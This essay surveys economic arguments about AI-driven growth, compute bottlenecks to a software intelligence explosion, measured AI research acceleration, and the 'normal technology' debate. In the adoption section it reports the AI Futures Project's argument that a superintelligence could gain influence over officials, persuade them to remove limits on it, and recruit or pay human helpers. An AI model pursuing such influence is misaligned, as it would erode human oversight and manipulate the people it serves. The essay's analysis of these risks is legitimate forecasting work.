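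The value of σ may also change over time. *AI and Scale* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, applies a model of automation to computer vision. As adoption spreads, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. AI replaces workers easily at first, but the work that remains is harder to do without. Someone who measured σ early on would therefore be too optimistic about later growth.

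Peter McCluskey disputes Jones's view of how fast automation will proceed. In July 2026, after hearing Jones speak, he wrote on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that he expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than twice the figure in Jones's fastest scenario. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to another. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this effect.

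McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour by around 2030. Human labour would then stop being the weak link, and in his view σ would no longer matter. He thinks this disagreement explains nearly all of the difference between his forecast and Jones's.

The economists would accept much of the reasoning, since growth also explodes in their models once machines do everything. They disagree with McCluskey about when that will happen, and his evidence doesn't justify his confidence. He relies partly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, but that measure covers mostly software work, and he simply asserts that the trend will extend to physical work. Robots that handle objects skilfully in a laboratory may still be years away from being able to rewire a house.

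McCluskey is also wrong that σ would stop mattering. It would matter for whatever became scarce next, and he expects limits such as energy to remain. But robots can build more solar panels and power lines faster than anyone can produce more experienced electricians. Replacing a slow weak link with a faster one would raise the growth rate even if σ didn't change.

### The popular argument and the economic one

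Accelerationists who cite bottlenecks make an informal version of the weak-link argument. Chollet came close to the economists' version in 2017, when he wrote that the slowest-improving part of a system holds back the rest. Verdon has named thermodynamics, the light cone and the supply of nuclear reactors as reasons AI won't undergo an intelligence explosion.

To argue that a limit is a bottleneck, economists have to show that the scarce input is essential, that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, and that the input will stay scarce because nobody can automate it or produce it quickly. They also have to say how fast the input will grow. The result is a forecast of the growth rate, which can still be high.

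To test Verdon's argument about reactors, suppose that AI needs electricity and everything else in equal measure, and that everything else becomes unlimited. Suppose also that σ is 0.5, an invented value but one low enough to make electricity a serious bottleneck. With today's electricity supply, output could at most double. If AI's electricity use grows nearly fivefold by 2030, as the International Energy Agency's projection roughly implies, the ceiling rises to nearly ten times today's output. Verdon's argument leads to a plateau only if the electricity supply stops growing, or if σ is so low that extra software is nearly useless.

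Aghion and colleagues argue that if electricity is essential, physical laws such as those of thermodynamics could ultimately constrain economic growth, even in a world with a superintelligence. They point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made only modest gains in efficiency. Carnot's theorem, which limits how much of a heat source's energy an engine can turn into work, leaves power stations little room to improve.

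This is stronger than Verdon's argument from the limits of computation, because power stations are fairly close to their physical limit and chips are not. But that limit doesn't stop growth by itself. Carnot's theorem limits how much electricity a station gets from its fuel, not how many stations machines can build, and solar panels need no fuel. Aghion and his co-authors accept that if machines could cheaply do all the remaining tasks, growth might continue and even accelerate.

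The economists' numbers are uncertain, and their forecasts change considerably with σ or the pace of automation. But a critic can see which number to dispute, as McCluskey did. A claim that physics rules out a runaway is hard to dispute in this way because it gives no rate to check.

Accelerationists should also hesitate before adopting the economists' conclusion. If weak links slow growth so much that income is only 13 per cent above trend in 2060, they delay effective accelerationism's promised abundance as well as the explosion that safety advocates fear.

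### Output can crawl while capability runs

All of these forecasts are about output, which can grow slowly while capability grows very fast. The economists' favourite example of this is the 100-million-fold rise in desktop computing power, which was an explosion in capability by any ordinary standard.

The formula for infinitely productive machines implies the same for AI. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by less than 1 per cent if AI became infinitely good at software tomorrow. An intelligence explosion may therefore happen long before it shows up in growth figures.

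Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about these effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Two people can therefore both expect superhuman AI in 2030 and disagree completely about growth in 2035.

Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Making a car faster requires improving many parts, but cutting the brake line is enough to wreck it. Similarly, an AI that is superhuman only at software could raise output very little and still help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Although Jones is one of the main proponents of the case for slow growth, he says in his slides that it is easy to justify spending about $100 billion a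 year on AI safety in the United States, a third of one per cent of output.

How weak links affect AI capability depends on how the laboratories that develop AI work, since they have scarce inputs of their own. If AI does all the thinking in a laboratory, the most obvious remaining weak link is computing power for experiments. Economists have begun to estimate σ separately for that case.

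## Computing power for AI experiments

An AI company that replaced its researchers with faster AI systems but bought no more chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. Specialists disagree about whether its progress would then stall. A software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of hardware, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop it even if the AI systems were brilliant researchers.

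### What an experiment costs

Most experiments in AI research are training runs. To test a new way of connecting the parts of a network, a researcher trains two small models, one with the change and one without, on the same data and with the same amount of computation, then checks which is better at predicting text that wasn't in the training data. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes and extrapolates the trend to the size of the company's next leading model.

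Ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, so laboratories also want to run some tests closer to full size, and these need more computation as the leading models grow. Suppose that each such test takes 1 per cent of the computation in the laboratory's largest training run. A laboratory whose largest run takes 10^25 operations, and which has 10^26 operations a year for experiments, can run up to 1,000 of these tests a year. If its largest run grows tenfold and its computing power for experiments grows threefold, it can run at most 300.

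Other experiments are much cheaper. A researcher can try out new instructions or software tools for a finished model without training anything.

### How much depends on σ

Research requires both thinking and research compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one makes up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how fast research would go, relative to today, if AI multiplied the amount of thinking while research compute stayed the same. It uses the economists' production function with equal weights on the two inputs.

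| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in thinking produces most of the maximum possible speed-up. In each of the other three rows, ten times the thinking makes research about three times as fast, but a million times the thinking makes it between 14 and 1,000 times as fast, depending on the row. A modest speed-up today is therefore poor evidence of how large the speed-up will eventually be.

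A limit on the speed of research is also different from a limit on what research can achieve. A laboratory working at sixteen times today's pace would be formidable while that pace lasted. But if ideas kept getting harder to find, the laboratory would slow down once extra thinking stopped helping, because nothing else would offset the growing difficulty.

### Davidson's answer to the objection

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. He gives an intuitive form of it, which runs roughly as follows:

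1. Researchers can't work out by reasoning alone which ideas will improve an AI, so they have to run experiments.
2. Experiments take compute.
3. AI researchers could use compute more carefully than people do, but only up to a point.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.
5. So, on fixed compute, progress eventually slows down.

The more precise form of the argument uses σ, and Davidson takes it from a post by Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other industries and cited a study that put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. They thought this was already low enough for a software intelligence explosion to "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement". Davidson estimates that with a σ of about 0.7, research on fixed compute could never go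 more than about six times as fast as today. The other economic estimates he had heard of imply limits between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

He doubts that figures from factories apply to AI laboratories. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure what happens when a firm gets more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how fast AI progress would go if every researcher in a laboratory were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times as fast, with no increase in headcount.

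Most of his other replies concern ways to get more from the same chips. AI researchers could think of better ideas, design smaller and more informative experiments, stop unpromising runs early and make all the software involved more efficient. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress would then increase both inputs, but the objection depends on one of them being fixed.

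A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that the number of such experiments doesn't rise. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Davidson also notes that the number of near-full-size experiments the world had enough chips to run fell significantly over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over that period, but it didn't.

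The historical reply is good evidence that laboratories can manage with fewer full-size tests. But over the same years they hired many more people and trained much larger models. Some algorithms also show their value only in large models, a problem that Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Their examples are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and "mixture of experts" (which uses only part of a network at a time). An automated researcher with a small budget for experiments might have tested either one and rejected it.

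Davidson also points out that AI can improve by several routes. For example, researchers can build better tools around a finished model or have models generate training data for their successors. The production function assumes that research is limited by its scarcest input, but if one of these routes needs little compute, AI researchers can concentrate on it.

Davidson's most ambitious reply is that σ rises with time. Charles Jones has suggested that when one input becomes abundant, firms are at first short of the others, but later invent methods that make better use of the abundant one. This takes factories years, but Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They would still have to find out whether the new methods worked, which might itself take experiments. He notes that, in the extreme case, an unlimited number of AI systems could do an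 experiment's arithmetic through their own reasoning. He grants that this isn't feasible, and it would save no chips anyway, because AI researchers themselves run on chips that could have been used for experiments.

Davidson gives the most weight to the variety of routes and to his view that low limits on speed are implausible. If σ were 0.5, adding trillions of the most intelligent researchers possible to a laboratory would only double its pace. He finds any limit below 10 times the current pace implausible and doubts limits below 30 times, so he thinks σ for AI research most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers and acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low limit.

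He puts the chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. An explosion here means that effective compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. The remaining 60 to 90 per cent includes cases where compute isn't the obstacle, such as when the returns to research are too low however many chips the laboratory has.

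### One set of data and two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, first published in July 2025, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to replace the borrowed figures with a measurement from AI companies themselves. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They assume that each laboratory buys the cheapest mixture of staff and research compute that will do the job. If the two can easily replace each other, a laboratory should switch heavily to compute when compute becomes cheaper compared with staff. In symbols,

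ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. With σ at 0.5, research compute per employee should rise about threefold. It should rise tenfold with σ at 1 and about 380-fold with σ at 2.58.

In the first version of the model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, compute and thinking can easily replace each other, so a shortage of compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

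The second version replaces research compute with the number of full-size experiments that a laboratory could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

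The results reverse because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages as the leading models grew rapidly. Laboratories bought far more calculations per employee, as they would if compute were a good substitute for people. But if people could replace full-size experiments, laboratories should have moved their spending strongly towards staff, and the second estimate implies that they didn't.

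Whitfill and Wu see merits in both versions. The first uses relatively better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero.

The data are weak evidence in either case, as the paper acknowledges. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Wages for many of the years are estimates based on job advertisements and salary websites, and the data on which chips each company was using are partly guesswork. The analysis also treats all researchers as equally good.

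The weakest figure is the one for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every laboratory in every year, which fixes the number of full-size experiments at one third. The data therefore contain no variation in the input that the second version is about. Training compute appears on both sides of their equation and cancels out, which leaves an estimate of how staff numbers moved with prices. They warn in a footnote that this result "could be badly wrong" because of the fixed ratio.

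The first result is also fragile. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. These values lie on opposite sides of 1, the most important threshold in their theory, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would cap the speed-up at about 300-fold, a limit too high to matter much in the early stages.

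In their theory, if σ is above 1, an explosion only requires r, the returns to research, to be above 1 too. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is harder to meet because thinking accounts for only part of the research effort. If σ is below 1, each improvement must make the next proportional improvement easier to find. If that were the case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

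This last conclusion depends on whether better software also lets a laboratory run more useful experiments on the same compute, as Davidson argues it does. If doubling the efficiency of software doubled both the thinking and the number of useful experiments, research effort would double whatever σ was, and an explosion could happen even with σ at 0.5. In the second version of the model, better software doesn't add useful experiments as long as the laboratory keeps making its leading models more capable, because better algorithms raise the standard that a full-size experiment has to meet. A laboratory could get around this by holding the ability of its models steady for a while and using the efficiency gains to run more of them.

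### Three years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the size of such an explosion. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the total amount of thinking by 900. The compute for experiments stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

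Davidson and Houlden first estimate the immediate jump in the speed of software progress. Five AI researchers surveyed in another study gave answers implying about a tenfold jump when asked directly, and about a 28-fold jump when asked about each source of the gain separately. Other researchers thought that having a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by only 40 per cent. If that is right, halving a researcher's compute would slow progress by about 14 per cent, and compute would be a fairly weak bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a midpoint of 8-fold.

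What happens next depends on r, and their central estimate of it is 1.2. They started with 1.4, a figure from research on image recognition, and raised it to about 4, mainly because better training also makes AI systems smarter. They then lowered it to 3, because the number of experiments would no longer grow with the supply of chips, and to 1.7, because researchers on fixed hardware can't make the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns worsen over time. The two deductions for fixed compute cut the estimate by more than half, and slightly larger ones would put r below 1.

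They then ran a large number of simulations with different values for these inputs:

| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress means a tenfold rise in effective compute, which is roughly what hardware and software together have recently delivered each year. The first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3 came three years after that. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact percentages. They think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach without a radically new approach to AI.

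They also assume that σ is exactly 1, which affects their larger numbers more than their smaller ones. By the simple formula behind the first table, 900 times the thinking would speed up research 30-fold with σ at 1 and eightfold with σ at 0.8. Their midpoint of 8 for the initial jump therefore already allows for a moderate bottleneck. But with σ at 0.8 the pace could only double once more, whereas with σ at 1 it could keep rising until software neared its own limits. A moderate bottleneck would therefore reduce the 20 per cent much more sharply than the 60 per cent.

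### The sceptics from Epoch AI and Mechanize

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Both worked at Epoch AI. In 2025 they and Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They want automation to come quickly and expect it to transform the economy, but mostly through AI that does ordinary jobs, with chips, robots and factories growing alongside it.

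Their economic argument is far more useful to accelerationists than an appeal to thermodynamics, because it allows for AI becoming very powerful without a sudden jump in capability inside one laboratory. Erdil still gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a chance of about 20 per cent, so he doesn't treat the argument as proof.

If σ is about 0.7, the bottleneck limits the speed-up in research to between five and six times. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, software efficiency doubles every three months at today's pace, and each tenfold improvement makes the next proportional gain about 1.8 times as hard. A rough calculation from these assumptions suggests that efficiency would rise 100-fold in about seven months and 1,000-fold in about fourteen, by which time the pace would have fallen back to today's. At today's pace, a 1,000-fold rise would take thirty months.

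This burst of progress fades out, as the sceptics predict, but only after three orders of magnitude. It would fade within one order of magnitude only if ideas became harder to find about three times as steeply. Davidson says he isn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at less than one. So a bottleneck as tight as the one in manufacturing would rule out a runaway, but people might still have to cope with two and a half years of software progress in little more than one year.

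A more extreme view leaves thinking out of the equation. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive numbers. For A to grow at a steady rate, E has to grow steadily too, and the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth of experiment compute halved, the growth of software efficiency would eventually halve as well, and so would growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A million AI researchers would make no difference. OpenAI's research and development compute did rise together with task length between 2018 and 2025, but so did its staff, and a model with researchers in place of compute might have fitted the same years.

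Karthik Tadepalli takes a position between the camps in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026. He separates two kinds of progress. More capable AI systems can take over a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient ones do more work per chip on the tasks they have already taken over. In his model, an explosion on fixed compute needs both kinds to be fast enough, and extra progress of one kind can't make up for too little of the other. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is on the borderline. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. The pace of efficiency gains is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, accounting for 45 per cent of it.

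### How much AI already speeds up research

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. The company later reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR who was giving his own opinion, worked out what this implies for research.

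Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it took up half of the time before AI, and σ between coding and the rest of the job is 1, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Thomas Kwa found that this estimate barely changes for other plausible values of σ. He also ruled out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because the amount of code had increased eightfold. Under that bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding would at most double the amount of code, since researchers would have no reason to write more.

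Some of that code may be padding, or the sort of project that nobody would have bothered with by hand. After allowing for this, Kwa's central estimate was that AI made researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The effect on AI progress would be smaller because of compute. He used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research and development = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

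With compute fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up the work by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the speed requires making them 3.5 times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called the present size of this effect an especially tractable point of disagreement. He would substantially shorten his forecasts if it were much larger than he expected.

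METR published a better measurement in November, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

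Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the main weaknesses. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the deleted parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding most relevant to the dispute about compute.

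Even so, METR's estimate surprised people who had made careful forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster during the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4 per cent chance. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, and the present pace is five months ahead of it. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI.

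Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts rest too heavily on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that forecasters expect AI to complete with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This weakens predictions that AI will soon run whole projects alone. It matters less for METR's main result, because an AI that can only do short tasks may still save researchers a lot of time.

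### Is compute behind the acceleration?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic project. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the amount of extra labour it would take:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widens this to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.
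2. Better algorithms come from labour and from compute for experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or roughly four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required rise is higher, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that the newest internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which fits her estimate. She compares a tenfold rise to getting ten days of work done for every day that passes outside, which is different from giving each employee a team of ten.

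In Cotra's reasoning, the need for experiment compute slows progress but doesn't cap it, and she doesn't count growth in that compute as a cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this growth probably was a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

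Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the speed of research takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. In the second case, compute accounts for nearly half of the speed-up. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for growth in research compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 per cent, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent. If he is right, some of the apparent self-improvement by AI comes from the company buying more chips, and a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without extra chips, is further away than the headline figure suggests. His result also strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

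### What a bottleneck would look like

The table extends Cotra's calculation to values of σ below 1, again with equal weights and fixed research compute. The second column gives the rise in labour needed to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. The third shows the effect if AI then raised labour from ten to a hundred times its original level.

| σ | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast | Effect on their pace when labour goes from 10-fold to 100-fold |
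|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 times | 3.2 times as fast |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 2 times as fast |
| 0.7 | 12 times | 1.5 times as fast |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 1.1 times as fast |

Taken at face value, the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff matches a σ of 0.7, the value from manufacturing, but it points to a σ between 0.8 and 1 if algorithms are really improving three times as fast. The figure is also a self-report, and self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought that AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about as much. The present evidence shows at most that σ is above 0.5, and it doesn't show even that if much of the speed-up came from extra research compute.

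The third column is more useful because the results for different values of σ diverge as labour grows. If compute were a bottleneck, AI researchers would keep getting faster and more numerous, but algorithmic progress would stop accelerating. At about the same time, researchers would wait longer for chips to test their finished ideas, and laboratories would move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, since another thousand researchers would add almost nothing. A company that suddenly received more chips would also speed up much more than one that received a better AI researcher.

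If compute is a weak constraint, algorithmic progress should keep accelerating even in months when a laboratory's research compute stays level. Checking this requires tracking research compute, the amount of useful work that AI does, and the efficiency of algorithms at a fixed scale. Companies have these figures but publish few of them. A laboratory could also test this directly by giving one group of projects extra chips to run AI researchers and another group the same number of extra chips for experiments, then comparing how much each group improved its algorithms.

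## Slow adoption and whether it slows danger

Even a laboratory with all the computing power it wanted would have to wait for the rest of the world to make use of its AI. Many sceptics find this delay reassuring. Their argument from friction runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes the world only when people and organisations put it to use.
2. To do that, firms have to reorganise their work, courts and regulators have to settle who is liable for mistakes, and somebody has to build the robots and factories.
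3. These steps take years or decades, and a more intelligent AI doesn't shorten them much.
4. So even very capable AI changes the world gradually.
5. Gradual change gives people time to notice problems and correct them.

The economists' weak-links argument supports the fourth step as it applies to output. The fifth step is about danger, and it holds only if dangerous uses of AI must go through the same slow stages as useful ones.

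### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform society too, but over decades.

They distinguish invention (new methods), innovation (products that use those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products through the economy). Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and give an example of each stage from software. The hospital column applies the same stages to medicine.

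| Stage | Software | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | A model that can interpret scans |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | An approved product that works with the hospital's records |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Some doctors use it for second opinions |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | The hospital changes its staffing, and the law settles who is liable |

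Each stage of adopting a technology has its own speed limit. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Safety concerns slow adoption further when mistakes have serious consequences. The essay's example is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

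Better ideas can also fail to spread between firms. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American firms for more than four decades. Firms got at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and those ideas still helped them grow, but something that affected all firms alike was holding growth down. One possible cause is that ideas now spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest. If so, many more ideas from AI might do little for most of the economy.

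Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model may be able to run an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. Capability can jump when a laboratory finishes a training run, while power depends on access, money and legal authority, which people can withhold. Narayanan repeated this distinction in October 2026 in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an interview on The Ezra Klein Show.

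They apply the distinction to self-improvement in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

### What accelerationists can borrow

Narayanan and Kapoor are not accelerationists. They want independent audits of AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They made these proposals in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025 with three members of the AI Futures Project, which produced the "AI 2027" scenario. The statement favours the spread of AI through the economy but rejects "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

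Accelerationists do share several of their conclusions. Both groups reject a fast takeoff, think drastic restrictions would do more harm than good, and prefer to adapt to risks as they appear. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan sees no need to pause AI or to ban open models, which anyone can download and run. But the law review site Jotwell notes that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

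Slow adoption is an awkward argument for accelerationists because much of the delay in the essay comes from regulation, liability and professional caution, which they want to reduce. Removing these obstacles would also remove part of their reason for thinking that people will have time to react.

### The reply from "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, debated Narayanan in June 2025 on the Limitless podcast episode *AI DEBATE*. Kokotajlo argued that an intelligence explosion was approaching fast, while Narayanan argued that AI would remain controllable and reshape society slowly. They spent part of the debate on capability and power.

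That summer, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, argued in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The paper cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

The "AI 2027" scenario requires only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. As dkalish recounts in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the scenario includes a superhuman programmer working at 30 times human speed by March 2027. Its first job is AI research, which doesn't have to wait for car makers or hospitals to reorganise.

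The group also thinks that AI could gain influence through people before it controls any machinery. It cites another survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. An official who routinely follows a model's advice gives the model some power, even without any formal decision to do so. The group thinks a superintelligence could use such influence to get officials to cut the red tape holding it back.

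How far this could go depends partly on how persuasive AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that nothing suggests human persuaders have reached the limit of persuasion. An AI also might not need to be more persuasive than people. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, ten million conversations would produce about 1,000 helpers, and an AI with money could also pay people to help.

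So far, the evidence on social effects favours Narayanan and Kapoor. They call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following five years "eerily accurate", but he has conceded to one of them that its predictions about social effects were mostly inaccurate. Second Thoughts also quotes one of the scenario's creators as acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. These forecasts concerned much weaker systems than a superintelligence, but they show that a forecaster who predicts capabilities correctly can easily misjudge their effects.

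Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so a better learner could need far less data.

This answer applies to learning to drive, but not to proving that the driver is safe. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. Driving that far would take more than forty years with 100 cars each covering 150 miles a day, or about five months with 10,000 cars. A cleverer AI wouldn't reduce the number of miles needed, although regulators could shorten the wait by allowing more cars on the road or accepting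 other evidence.

In their joint statement, the two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that things would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that, because they think such a system would have to learn through long contact with the real world and could not be developed in a laboratory alone.

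They acknowledge in their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in the July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past such as self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The argument from friction is therefore about what would follow an intelligence explosion, and accelerationists can't use it to show that none will happen.

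### Robots that build robots

Barriers to adoption look strongest where AI needs new machines, and the AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers than office work. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, discusses in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) how quickly those barriers could fall, including how soon robots from existing factories could take over the economy.

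A million robots that could do all the work of making more robots would become a billion after ten doublings. That would take twenty years at two years per doubling, which fits the idea of gradual change, but only two and a half years at three months per doubling.

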